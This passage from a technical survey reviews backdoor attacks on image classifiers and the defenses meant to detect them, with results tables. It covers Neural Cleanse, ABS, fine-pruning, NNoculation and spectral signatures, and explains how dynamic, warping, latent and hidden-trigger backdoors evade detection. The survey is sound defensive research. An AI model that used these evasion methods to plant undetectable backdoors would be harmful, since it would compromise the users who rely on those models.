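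Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the number of target labels, writing that an attacker is unlikely to risk detection by planting many backdoors. But in their experiments, extra targets made each backdoor harder for the outlier test to find, and the digit, traffic sign and PubFig models could hold a trigger for every label without losing clean accuracy. Adding targets weakened the attack only in the 1,283-label model, where average success fell once more than 15.6% of the labels were targets. An attacker who knows how the test works would therefore have a good reason to plant more backdoors.

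Wang and colleagues are more cautious about trigger size. After reporting the failure with large squares, they say that larger triggers are generally more obvious to people, but that there may be ways to make a trigger both larger and less obvious. They leave these to future work, though the blended images of 2017 were already an example.

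## Tests with larger and more varied triggers, from 2019

Neural Cleanse works only if the trigger is small compared with the changes that would send inputs to other labels. Two methods from late 2019 also reconstruct triggers for users who receive a model, but each replaces this condition with a different assumption. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) assumes that a single neuron can set off the backdoor, and a method from Duke University assumes that the user knows roughly how large the trigger is. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at New York University tested these methods and the older ones on the same backdoored models, with triggers that ranged from a Post-it note to a photo filter.

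### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *ABS*, Yingqi Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) argue that a trigger need not be small, since nobody knows it exists until the attacker uses it. (Kang Liu of *Fine-Pruning* is a different researcher.) In their tests on one CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those whose trigger covered 6%, and none with larger triggers. Wang and colleagues had reported limits between 18% and 39% for other networks and images, so a user has little idea what the limit is for her own model.

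In the threat model of *ABS*, the user has the model and at least one clean image per class. The attacker controls training but uses only one trigger per target label, and the trigger works on images of every class.

The user runs a clean image through the network and picks a neuron $n$. She keeps the other neurons in its layer at their observed values and varies the activation $x$ of $n$. A neuron $j$ in the next layer then outputs

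$$f_j(x) = \max(0,\; w_{nj}\,x + c_j),$$

where $c_j$ collects the fixed contributions of the other neurons. This is a straight line with one bend. Later layers add such lines together and bend them again, so the score $Z_t(x)$ that the network gives label $t$ consists of straight pieces. Computing every bend exactly could take on the order of $N^k$ steps for $k$ layers of $N$ neurons, so ABS samples the curve instead.

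If $n$ carries a backdoor, the curve for the target label should have a high peak whichever image the user starts from. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and raising it to 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2. ABS measures how far a neuron can lift label $t$ by

$$\text{lift}_t(n) = \min_{i}\Big(\max_x Z_t^{(i)}(x) - Z_t^{(i)}(x_i)\Big),$$

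where $i$ runs over the clean images that do not belong to $t$ and $x_i$ is the neuron's ordinary activation on image $i$. The minimum excludes neurons that lift the label for some images only. ABS then ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest lift, because a neuron for a common feature tends to lift several labels at once.

Some honest neurons also pass this test, so the user tries to build a trigger for each of the ten best candidates. She looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern that turn a clean image $x$ into $x'$ and minimize

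$$w_1 D(x, x') - w_2\, a_n(x') + w_3 |m| - w_4\, \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x').$$

$a_n(x')$ is the candidate's activation, $D$ measures how much the other neurons in its layer change, and SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two images are. In a clean network, neurons respond to overlapping parts of the picture, so it is hard to raise one neuron's activation without changing the others. This is easier with a neuron that training has tied to a trigger. For photo filters, the search replaces the mask with a simple transformation of the whole image.

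The user then applies each reconstructed trigger to clean images she has held back, and measures what share of them the model assigns to one label. Qiu and colleagues report that the released code flags a model when this share exceeds 88%.

Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. In the backdoored models, reconstructed triggers worked on 77% to 100% of images. In the clean models, the highest rate was 80% for two types of CIFAR-10 network and between 5% and 65% for the rest. With the 88% limit, all the clean models would therefore have passed, but so would at least one backdoored model.

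Liu and colleagues also compared ABS with Neural Cleanse, mostly on triggers covering about 6% of the image. With one image per class, Neural Cleanse found at most a third of the backdoors. With the full training set, it found 60% to 78% of those with pixel triggers in the CIFAR-10 and traffic sign models they had trained themselves, but at most a third of those with photo filters. They report 95% to 100% for ABS on pixel triggers and 90% to 100% on filters, but these figures are the average success rate of its reconstructed triggers, not the share of backdoors it detected. ABS probably did better, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

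ABS was also faster than Neural Cleanse in these tests, taking 26 minutes rather than 14 hours on the deepest traffic sign network. Guo and colleagues point out that stimulation takes longer as the number of neurons grows, and ABS needed about five hours for a large face recognition model.

ABS depends on a single neuron standing out, so Liu and colleagues tested it on models trained in three ways to prevent this. ABS still found all these backdoors, but had to examine 40 candidates instead of ten. It did less well against other attacks. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) describes an attack that adjusts the trigger and the model together to evade a given defense. A re-implementation of ABS detected the ordinary version nearly every time, but often missed the adjusted one, especially when the trigger was large. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*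 (2024) reports attack success rates between 93.9% and 99.0% on six image collections after ABS had tried to deactivate the compromised neurons. The paper attributes this to triggers that shift the activations of many neurons instead of pushing a few to abnormal values.

### Many triggers of a known size

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, which introduced the Duke method, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) first reconstructed one backdoored model's trigger several times from different random starts. The results varied widely, and many worked better than the attacker's own trigger. The model had learned a region of working triggers around the original, so repairing it by unlearning a single reconstruction might leave the original trigger working.

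They therefore reconstruct the region. Let $F(\Delta)$ be the success rate of a trigger $\Delta$, which the user can estimate by applying it to clean images. She trains a small network $G$ that turns random noise $z$ into triggers, by minimizing

$$\max\big(0,\; \beta - F(G(z))\big) - \alpha\,\hat{I}.$$

The first term is zero once the triggers succeed at a rate of at least $\beta$. The term $\hat{I}$ estimates how varied the triggers are, so it rewards the network for covering the region rather than a single point in it. The user then adds many of these triggers to clean images, keeps the correct labels, and retrains the model on them.

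Qiao and colleagues tested 3×3 triggers on CIFAR-10. A trigger of this size has $2^9 = 512$ possible black-and-white patterns, or 51 if rotations, reflections and color swaps count as the same pattern. All 51 had attack success rates above 92% before the repair, which lowered the average to 3.4% and the worst case to 5.9%. Unlearning with the attacker's own trigger, which no real user has, lowered the average to 2.4%. A simplified stand-in for Neural Cleanse, which unlearned one reconstructed trigger, did about as well on easy patterns, but in its worst run the attack still succeeded more than 51% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found a single reconstruction nearly as good as the original trigger, but almost all their triggers were solid white squares.

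The target label was also easy to find. Reconstructed triggers succeeded more than 94% of the time for the true target and less than 6% for any other label. Neural Cleanse finds a working trigger for every label, so it has to compare their sizes. When the size is known and the search is limited to nine pixels, it finds no working trigger for the other labels, and the success rate is enough to identify the target.

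A user who outsources training is not told the size of the trigger. If she allows too few pixels, she may miss the backdoor, and if she allows too many, labels the attacker did not target may look suspicious. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest treating the size as a maximum in future work. Their triggers covered less than 1% of the image, so the experiments do not show how well the method works on large ones.

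### The side-by-side test of 2020

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, were the first to test these defenses against a broad set of attacks. Garg had co-written both *BadNets* and *Fine-Pruning*, so one of the defenses they tested was his own. They assumed a user who downloads a model from a repository and has a small clean dataset.

Veldanda and Garg built nine backdoored models. One trigger had two parts, a yellow triangle and a red square, and worked only when both were present. Another was a photo filter over the whole image. The face recognition models responded to sunglasses, lipstick or colored eyebrows, and two of them to all three. One digit model came from clean-label poisoning. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent. Where a model has three triggers, the order is lipstick, eyebrows, sunglasses. An asterisk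 means Veldanda and Garg had to tell the defense the target label.

| Backdoor | No defense | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each to the next digit | 97.8 / 95.9 | 97.6 / 57.4 | failed | failed |
| Digits, clean-label | 89.0 / 100 | 99.1 / 14.7 | 97.7 / 4.8* | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, two-part trigger | 87.7 / 99.9 | 88.3 / 99.6 | 88.6 / 99.8* | not applicable |
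| Traffic signs, Post-it note | 95.5 / 99.8 | 94.6 / 99.7 | 95.2 / 12.4 | not applicable |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | 95.1 / 90.1 | 95.4 / 45.5 | 95.8 / 29.0 | 93.7 / 5.6* |
| Faces, sunglasses | 97.9 / 100 | 97.2 / 96.0 | 95.7 / 38.1* | 77.6 / 1.9* |
| Faces, lipstick | 97.2 / 91.5 | 97.9 / 90.5 | 97.1 / 28.4* | not applicable |
| Faces, three triggers, one target | 95.8 / 92.2, 92.2, 100 | 97.3 / 45.0, 64.7, 94.9 | 93.4 / 0, 0, 8.7* | not applicable |
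| Faces, three triggers, three targets | 95.9 / 91.5, 91.4, 100 | 96.9 / 52.4, 82.3, 0 | 94.2 / 30.8, 0, 95.7* | not applicable |

No defense worked against every attack. If an attack success rate below 20% counts as a repair, fine-pruning succeeded only against the clean-label backdoor. After fine-pruning, the two-part trigger still had a success rate of 99.62%, and the Post-it note 99.69%. Neural Cleanse was designed for attacks with a small trigger and one target label, such as the Post-it attack, whose success rate it cut to 12.39%. Its other two successes came only after Veldanda and Garg supplied the target label.

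Neural Cleanse failed against the two-part trigger even with that help, leaving attack success at 99.82%. Veldanda and Garg say the method assumes the trigger is small and in one piece. But its formula allows a mask with two separate patches, so the problem may be the search, which could have settled on another pattern that also led to the target label.

The method of Qiao and colleagues often could not run, because it needs the trigger's size and location, and some of these triggers moved around or had several parts. ABS was available only as a program for CIFAR-10 and one network design, so Veldanda and Garg could test it on only one model, the one with the two-part trigger. It failed, as they had expected, because the backdoor needs several neurons to recognize both parts.

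The fifth defense, STRIP, inspects inputs after the user has deployed the model. It lays other images over each input, and a prediction that never changes suggests a trigger. When set to reject 3% of clean inputs, it missed 10% of the triggered faces with sunglasses, but it missed nearly every triggered input in the ten-target digit model and in both traffic sign models.

Veldanda and Garg trace the failures to three pitfalls. Some defenses had been tested only on backdoors trained with one choice of settings. Others restrict the trigger's size and shape, or assume a single target label. The third pitfall is relying on an explicit assumption without checking whether an attacker can get around it, and their example is ABS's assumption about a single neuron. This criticism is a little harsh, since Liu and colleagues had tested three attacks designed to avoid such a neuron, though none of them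 used a combination of triggers.

### How training settings can defeat fine-pruning

In *Fine-Pruning*, the defense reduced the success rate of a sunglasses backdoor in a face recognition model from 100% to 0%. Veldanda and Garg used the same trigger and changed only ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, the optimizer and the scaling of the pixel values. After the same defense, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

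Many sets of weights fit the clean and triggered training images equally well. In some, the backdoor has its own neurons, and in others it shares neurons with the clean task. The training loss measures only the model's outputs, so it does not favor either arrangement, and the training settings influence which one results. In the new sunglasses model, clean images also activated the backdoor neurons, so pruning damaged the classifier before reaching those neurons.

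The pruning-aware attack of 2018 had achieved the same effect on purpose, with decoy neurons. Here, the trainer needed no special procedure, so an attacker who did not know about fine-pruning could produce such a model by accident.

*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same group, gives much better results for fine-pruning on what appear to be the same models, since the figures before any defense are identical. Fine-pruning cut attack success to 24.12% for the Post-it note and 42.28% for the two-part trigger, but clean accuracy dropped by 3 to 9 percentage points across the models, compared with less than one point in 2020. Veldanda and colleagues say they did their best to tune the older defenses, so they probably pruned more. Fine-pruning can therefore work better than the 2020 figures suggest, but a real user can see only the loss of clean accuracy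 and has no way of knowing that she should accept it.

### Waiting for the attacker to use the trigger

*NNoculation* sorts the defenses by three restrictive assumptions:

| Defense | Limits the trigger's size or shape | Expects dedicated backdoor neurons | Expects one target for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | yes | no | yes |
| Qiao and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Fine-pruning | no | yes | no |
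| ABS | no | yes | yes |
| STRIP | no | no | yes |
| NNoculation | no | no | no |

The entry for ABS is slightly generous, because its search penalizes masks above a maximum size.

NNoculation avoids all three by not searching for the trigger in advance. The user first retrains the received model on her clean images, including some copies in which random noise replaces 10% to 60% of the pixels. She uses the highest learning rate that lowers clean accuracy by no more than about three percentage points. This weakens the backdoor without removing it. She then runs both the original and the retrained model on each input. They mostly give the same prediction on clean inputs, so she sets aside any input on which their predictions differ, because it may well contain a trigger.

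Once she has 200 such inputs, she trains a CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one collection into the style of another. Here it learns to add the trigger to her clean images, making them look like the ones she set aside. She can then retrain both models on triggered images with correct labels. The steps in the table below are the noise training and this second retraining. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

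| Backdoor | Fine-pruning, 2020 | Fine-pruning, 2021 | NNoculation, first step | NNoculation, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each to the next digit | 97.6 / 57.4 | 91.3 / 2.2 | 95.3 / 0 | 96.2 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, two-part trigger | 88.3 / 99.6 | 78.8 / 42.3 | 83.6 / 4.4 | 84.1 / 2.3 |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note | 94.6 / 99.7 | 92.3 / 24.1 | 92.9 / 13.4 | 93.0 / 0 |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | 95.4 / 45.5 | 88.4 / 3.8 | 93.3 / 3.3 | 92.3 / 3.2 |
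| Faces, sunglasses | 97.2 / 96.0 | 91.4 / 30.1 | 94.2 / 35.2 | 92.0 / 0 |
| Faces, lipstick | 97.9 / 90.5 | 91.6 / 1.7 | 94.0 / 32.3 | 93.2 / 0 |

Random noise alone worked almost as well against the Post-it note trigger as Neural Cleanse did with its elaborate search. Veldanda and colleagues take such results as a sign that the search may be futile unless it improves greatly.

Their method also assumes that the attacker uses the backdoor often enough for the user to collect examples. The main tests put the trigger on 20% of incoming images, and the method worked well once the share exceeded about 4%. An attacker who needs to open a door only once would never supply 200 examples, so the user would have only the first step, which left about a third of the sunglasses attacks working.

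NNoculation also assumes a user with plenty of computing power but little data. Training the CycleGAN takes her about five hours on a graphics processor. The customer in *BadNets* who outsources training is in nearly the opposite position. Veldanda and colleagues concede that fine-pruning is better suited to a user with limited resources.

They also limit the attacker to poisoning the training data, although a malicious trainer could edit the weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin study this case in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and argue that direct editing gives the attacker more freedom than poisoning and helps the backdoor evade many defenses.

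### Triggers that change with the image

Neural Cleanse, ABS and the method of Qiao and colleagues all test a candidate trigger by applying it to many clean images. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, removed the basis for this test. In their attack, a second network computes a separate trigger $g(x)$ for every image $x$, and the model ignores a trigger that appears on the wrong image. If $\mathcal{B}(x, g)$ is the image $x$ with trigger $g$ on it, the model $f$ satisfies

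$$f(\mathcal{B}(x_i, g(x_i))) = t, \qquad f(\mathcal{B}(x_j, g(x_i))) = y_j \quad \text{for } i \ne j,$$

where $t$ is the target label and $y_j$ the correct label of $x_j$. The smallest change that sends every image to $t$ no longer has to be small, because no single trigger of the attacker's does this. Even the safer half of the Neural Cleanse inequality, which seemed to follow from the definition of a backdoor, does not hold.

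The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with about the same accuracy on clean images as a clean model. When a trigger made for one image was placed on another, the model still classified 88% to 97% of such images correctly. Neural Cleanse gave all three models an anomaly index below 2, its threshold for flagging a backdoor. When Nguyen and Tran removed the requirement that each trigger work on only one image, the index on CIFAR-10 rose to 9.43, so this requirement defeats Neural Cleanse's search.

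Fine-pruning does not assume a fixed trigger, but it failed too. Clean accuracy was never much higher than attack success, however many neurons Nguyen and Tran pruned. They remark that the model has to match the trigger to the content of the image. It therefore probably needs many of the same neurons for the backdoor as for ordinary classification.

This flexibility also has drawbacks for the attacker. Someone has to compute the trigger after seeing the image, which is easy for an uploaded file but hardly possible for a sticker on a road sign. The triggers were also fairly conspicuous, and Nguyen and Tran left the problem of making them look natural to later work.

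### Triggers that warp the whole image

Their next attack, *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), made triggers hard to see by bending the whole picture very slightly, always in the same way. It adds no pixel pattern, so the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse cannot describe the change. The image filters that ABS can reconstruct do not move pixels either, and Liu and colleagues had explicitly left more complex transformations for future work.

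Attack success was about 99% or higher on all four image collections. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoored models, and on digits and CIFAR-10 they looked less suspicious than the clean ones. Fine-pruning again failed to separate the backdoor from the clean task. In a test with 40 people who had learned how the attack works, participants misjudged 28% of the images, clean and warped together, compared with at most 7.7% for older kinds of trigger, including patches and blended patterns. When Nguyen and Tran used a phone to photograph warped images on a screen, 96% were still classified as the target label.

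In Nguyen and Tran's first version, the models learned the small pixel artifacts that warping leaves behind instead of the warp itself. Neural Cleanse reconstructed these artifacts as a few scattered dots and flagged the models as backdoored. Nguyen and Tran had to change the training so that only the exact warp activated the backdoor. This result suggests that trigger reconstruction can work against careless attackers, because a model may respond to something simpler than the intended trigger.

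Nguyen and Tran also checked for a spectral signature, although in their setting the attacker trains the model and the user never sees the poisoned data. They compared the representations of 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped images. The scores of the two groups overlapped completely, even though the warped images made up 19% of the total, a share at which the method should do well.

NNoculation worked better. Veldanda and colleagues trained two models with this kind of trigger, and NNoculation reduced attack success from 99.9% to 0% on digits and from 94.5% to 0% on traffic signs, but lowered clean accuracy by about 3.5 points. Retraining with noise had already brought both attack rates to 0% before any triggered input arrived.

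### Triggers that work on certain classes only

A trigger can also look ordinary but work on only one class, like the Post-it note that affects stop signs. This violates the assumption that a trigger sends inputs from every class to the same target. Neural Cleanse can address this by searching separately for each pair of classes, but that search took too long to be practical for large models.

ABS can miss a backdoor that works on only one class because its lift formula takes a minimum. If a neuron raises "speed limit" only for stop signs, images of other classes pull its score down, and it may never become a candidate. Liu and colleagues report that ABS can probably still find some of these backdoors, but that it needs more clean images and raises more false alarms. Qiao and colleagues' method averages success over images of all classes. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that works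 on one of them would score only about 10%, far below what they observed for a real target.

*FaceHack* (2020) combines several of these difficulties, using facial characteristics as triggers. The triggers alter at least 77% of the image, and some work on only one class. The paper argues that ABS would miss such backdoors because ABS had been tested only on triggers covering up to 25% of the image, and because the effect would be spread over several neurons. It bases this argument on how ABS works and did not test it, because the released program could not run on face models.

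### A target class the received model does not have

All these scans check the received model's labels one by one, so they can only find a backdoor that targets one of those labels. The second user in *BadNets* downloads a model and retrains its last layers for her own task, so the attacker can choose a target label that the downloaded model does not have yet.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, call this a latent backdoor. Several of them had also worked on *Neural Cleanse*. They point out that an ordinary backdoor is tied to an output label, and transfer learning replaces the output layer. They tie the trigger to a representation instead. Suppose an attacker publishes a model that recognizes celebrities and wants to impersonate an employee of some company. The attacker trains an early part of the model, $h$, so that any face $x'$ with the trigger produces nearly the same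 representation as a photograph $x_t$ of the employee:

$$h(x') \approx h(x_t).$$

The published model has no label for this person. If the company downloads it, keeps $h$ unchanged and trains a new last layer $g$ on clean photographs of its staff, $g$ learns to assign $h(x_t)$ to the employee. It will therefore usually assign $h(x')$ to the employee too, so the company's own training completes the backdoor.

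A scan of the downloaded model cannot reveal the backdoor, however small the trigger is, because the model does not yet contain the target label. A scan could work only after the user has added her own classes. The attacker does not need her data or access to her training, and one published model can pass the backdoor on to many users.

The attacker has to guess which layers the user will leave unchanged. Yao and colleagues consider this easy, because publishers usually recommend which layers to freeze, and tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested retraining only the last one. Of the four defenses they evaluated, only retraining several layers during transfer learning disrupted the backdoor. This may lower clean accuracy, and it requires some of the training that the user downloaded the model to avoid.

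### Small triggers in clean models

Trigger reconstruction can also wrongly flag a model that nobody has tampered with. In the tests of ABS, two of the 20 clean models of one kind had a reconstructed trigger that sent 80% of images to the class "deer". The triggers resembled antlers. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and the models relied on them so heavily that adding antlers to another picture was usually enough to have it classified as a deer.

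Neural Cleanse can find the same natural features. Liu and colleagues tested it on a model with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target. Depending on the random start, it found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a pattern that looked like a wing the rest of the time. Neural Cleanse flags a label when its pattern is unusually small, and the wing-like pattern may not be small enough. A natural feature can therefore hide a real trigger, as well as make a label without a backdoor look suspicious.

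Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from the Caffe Model Zoo, the repository that Gu and colleagues had surveyed. Fifteen estimate a person's age group. For 14 of these, the best reconstructed trigger worked on 11% to 57% of images, but a trigger for the remaining model made it place 88% of faces in the group aged 25 to 32. Liu and colleagues call this model suspicious, or at least faulty, and cannot say which. The other 15 models classify gender. The highest success rate for a trigger among them was 86%, but others reached 83% and 80%. With only two classes, a fairly small change will push most images into one of them, so a high success rate is much weaker evidence of a backdoor.

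One proposed check is whether the reconstructed trigger also occurs in clean images of the target class, as antlers do in pictures of deer. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue dissertation, develops a related method that compares the features of a suspected trigger with the natural features that separate two classes. Such checks assume that the attacker's trigger doesn't resemble the target class's natural features, but an attacker who knew about them could choose one that does.

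### Searching in the representation instead of the pixels

A photo filter or a slight warp changes every image differently in its pixels, but it may have a consistent effect inside the network. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) moves the search there. The method, called FeatureRE, splits the model into an early part that computes a representation $a$ and a later part that turns $a$ into a label. It then describes the backdoor by a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ over the entries of $a$:

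$$H = \{\,a \mid m \odot a = m \odot t\,\},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A representation belongs to $H$ if its masked entries have the values given by $t$, whatever the other entries are. FeatureRE searches for $H$ together with a function that changes input images so that their representations fall close to it. This function can alter each image in its own way, so the trigger need not be a fixed patch.

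The user repeats the search for every label and flags a label if the reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 80% of images. As in Qiao and colleagues' method, the success rate can distinguish a backdoor's target label from the others only if something else limits the search. FeatureRE limits it by bounding the size of the mask $m$.

The assumption of a small trigger therefore now applies to the representation instead of the image. The attacker may change every pixel, but the backdoor must hold a limited number of entries in the representation constant across most triggered images. The target must still be one of the model's labels, which excludes latent backdoors. A backdoor that uses a direction spread across the whole representation, like the one Eggen and colleagues built in 2026, would be difficult to describe with a small mask.

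## Poisoned examples that resemble their target class, from 2019

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, the two defenses for data recipients, assume that the poisoned and clean examples of a class are separable in the network's representation. In the 2018 tests, the poisoned examples always came from another class and were mislabeled, which helped distinguish them from the clean ones. From 2019, researchers tested both defenses on poisoned examples in which this difference was weaker or absent. In most of these tests, the attacker only supplied data, which both defenses' threat models allow.

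### Poison with correct labels

Mislabeled pictures can expose an attack, because anyone who looks through the class "deer" will notice a truck. Clean-label poisoning avoids this risk by using real pictures of deer. In the best-known version, the attacker distorts the pictures to make them hard to classify, then adds the trigger. The network learns to rely on the trigger because the rest of the picture helps little with classification.

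Both defenses had relied on poisoned examples being mislabeled. Tran and colleagues expected a strong signal because the trigger has to change an example's label, but here the examples already resemble their target class, so the trigger changes no label. Activation clustering's reclassification test also fails to find labeling errors, because the labels match the examples.

Hayase and colleagues tried the attack on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of distortion. They compared spectral signatures and their simplified form of clustering with SPECTRE. Each cell gives the results for 250, 125 and 62 poisoned images, in that order.

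| Distortion | Attack success, no defense | Poison removed: spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to many pixels ($\ell_2$ limit) | 93%, 84%, 86% | 250, 1, 0 | 140, 17, 5 | 250, 125, 62 |
| Small changes to many pixels ($\ell_\infty$ limit) | 89%, 74%, 47% | 250, 0, 0 | 245, 24, 5 | 250, 125, 62 |
| Blends made by a generative network | 58%, 68%, 26% | 47, 28, 0 | 78, 20, 2 | 250, 125, 62 |

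Correct labels alone did not hide poisoned images from the spectral signatures defense. It removed all of them when there were 250, with either kind of pixel change. It removed almost none when there were half as many, although the attack still worked most of the time.

Wrong labels did not guarantee detection either. When Hayase and colleagues used a faint wave pattern as the trigger and labeled 500 trucks as deer, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time before the spectral signatures defense was applied and 97.6% after. The wrong label is therefore a less dependable cue than the 2018 papers suggested. As with the one-pixel triggers, the poisoned examples can still fail to stand out along the direction in which the class varies most.

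### How SPECTRE recovers the signal

Before SPECTRE can rescale the representations, it has to estimate the covariance of the clean examples, which are not marked as clean. Its estimate is close to the true covariance even when a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is corrupt, provided the clean data follows a normal distribution. But the estimator needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples for vectors with $d$ entries, and in these experiments $d$ was 4,096 and each class had only 5,000 clean images.

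SPECTRE first reduces the representations to the $k$ directions of greatest variance. If $k$ is too small, the reduction may discard the direction that separates the poison, and if $k$ is too large, the covariance estimate breaks down. No single value worked in all the experiments, so the method tries many values and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score.

The score itself is also new. Let $\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu)$ be the rescaled representation of example $i$, where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the estimated mean and covariance of the clean examples. Let $\tilde\Sigma$ be the covariance of all the rescaled examples, poison included. The score is

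$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0$, $Q$ is the identity matrix and the score depends only on the length of the vector. As $\alpha$ grows, the score depends increasingly on the top direction, the only one used in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, so the score takes several strong directions into account.

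SPECTRE helps when the attacker gives different poisoned images different triggers, so that no single direction contains the whole signal. With two triggers and 500 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 98.7% without a defense, 91.4% after spectral signatures and 0% after SPECTRE.

The same score can identify the target label, since the poisoned class tends to have the highest average. It identified the target in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. The user then has to clean only one class, though she would miss any second target. She still needs an upper bound on the amount of poison. Hayase and colleagues left one kind of poison for future research, in which the training images do not contain the trigger.

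### Poison without a visible trigger

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) introduced this kind of poison in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. Each poisoned image looks to a person like an ordinary, correctly labeled picture of the target class, but to the network it resembles a picture of another class with the trigger on it. The attacker keeps the trigger secret until using the backdoor.

In the main experiment, the user downloads a network already trained on ImageNet and retrains only its last layer to tell two classes apart. She has 800 clean images of each class, and the attacker has added 100 poisoned images to the target class. Over ten random pairs of classes, clean accuracy averaged 98.2%, compared with 99.3% without poison. Accuracy on triggered images of the other class fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. Ordinary *BadNets* poison, with wrong labels and visible triggers, lowered it to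 42.4%, so hiding the trigger weakened the attack very little. The attack was weaker on a classifier with a thousand classes, where 400 poisoned images gave a success rate of 36%.

Saha and colleagues then made detection easier for spectral signatures by specifying which class contained the poison and allowing the method to remove 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. (They give the total as 800 images, but the counts they list add up to 900.) The method removed no poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two.

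Picking 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, and spectral signatures caught fewer than that in nine of the ten pairs. The poisoned images must have looked more typical than many of the clean ones, at least along the direction the method examines.

Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of separation between the two groups. Their setup probably contributed. Tran and colleagues expected training to amplify the trigger's signal, but the layers that compute the representation came from a network trained on clean data, and the user never retrained them. The attack fits the threat model of spectral signatures, but the user does not follow the defense's procedure, which trains the whole network on the received data. When the user retrained three layers instead of one, the attack weakened, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 50.4% to 64.6%.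 Saha and colleagues do not report how well spectral signatures worked in that case.

*PiDAn* (Yue Wang and colleagues, 2022) later retested spectral signatures, but its results understate how well the defense can work. The retest added 400 poisoned images to classes of 800 and set the defense to remove 15% of the images, or 180 in a class of 1,200. Even a perfect ranking would have left 220 poisoned images behind. Spectral signatures removed between 0 and 174 of the 400, and the attack still succeeded at least 54.6% of the time. In the best case the ranking was close to perfect, so most of the failure there came from setting the bound on the poison too low.

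They also tested activation clustering with its silhouette score. Poisoned and clean classes both scored between 0.08 and 0.14. With a threshold of 0.10 on ImageNet classes, the test flagged 50% of the classes with hidden-trigger poison and 39.5% of the clean ones. The figures for *BadNets* poison were similar, 51% and 38.4%, so the hidden trigger did not cause the test's poor performance. When the user already knew which class was poisoned, clustering found 74.6% of the hidden-trigger images, not much less than the 80.3% it found with *BadNets*.

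PiDAn, the researchers' own method, weights each example by how poorly the main directions of its class describe it, then checks whether the weights form two groups. It found 95.8% of the hidden-trigger images in ImageNet classes, so these images do differ measurably from clean ones. But the method needs some clean images, and its signal fell below the detection threshold when only 5% of the examples were poisoned.

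### Triggers that need a particular source class

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, examined why ordinary poisoned examples separate so well from clean ones. They planted a backdoor in a traffic sign classifier using poisoned images from a single class. The trigger then sent 54.6% of images from all classes to the target label, along with 98.7% of random pictures that showed no traffic sign. The network had learned to treat the trigger as sufficient, so the rest of the image hardly affected the representation.

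They then built a source-specific backdoor, which works on triggered images from one class but not on those from other classes. The poisoned data includes triggered images with correct labels, so the network has to take the rest of the image into account. In the traffic sign tests, the trigger worked on 96% to 98% of images from the source class and 5% to 12% of images from other classes. The poisoned and clean representations of the target class overlapped when plotted along their two main directions.

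Tang and colleagues set activation clustering to catch 95% of the poisoned classes and counted how many clean classes it also flagged. It flagged none with ordinary backdoors, but with source-specific ones it flagged 77.5% of clean classes for traffic signs and 21.1% for CIFAR-10. They again used the silhouette test, not the reclassification test that the method's inventors recommend. They write that spectral signatures fails too, because it works in a similar way, but they give no figures.

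Their reply is a method called SCAn. It treats each representation as the sum of two parts,

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the same for all members of class $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between them. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a vector, not a share of poison.) In face recognition, $\mu_t$ would capture whose face it is, and $\varepsilon$ the pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that $\varepsilon$ follows the same distribution in every class. A poisoned class then has two centers, $\mu_1$ for the clean examples and $\mu_2$ for the poisoned ones.

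The user estimates the covariance $S_\varepsilon$ of the variation from a small clean dataset. She splits each class into the two groups that fit this model best and computes

$$J_t = \sum_{r} \Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j(r)})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j(r)})\Big],$$

where $j(r)$ is the group to which $r$ belongs. $J_t$ measures how much better two centers describe the class than one. Two centers nearly always fit somewhat better, so SCAn compares each class's value with those of the other classes, using the median absolute deviation as Neural Cleanse does.

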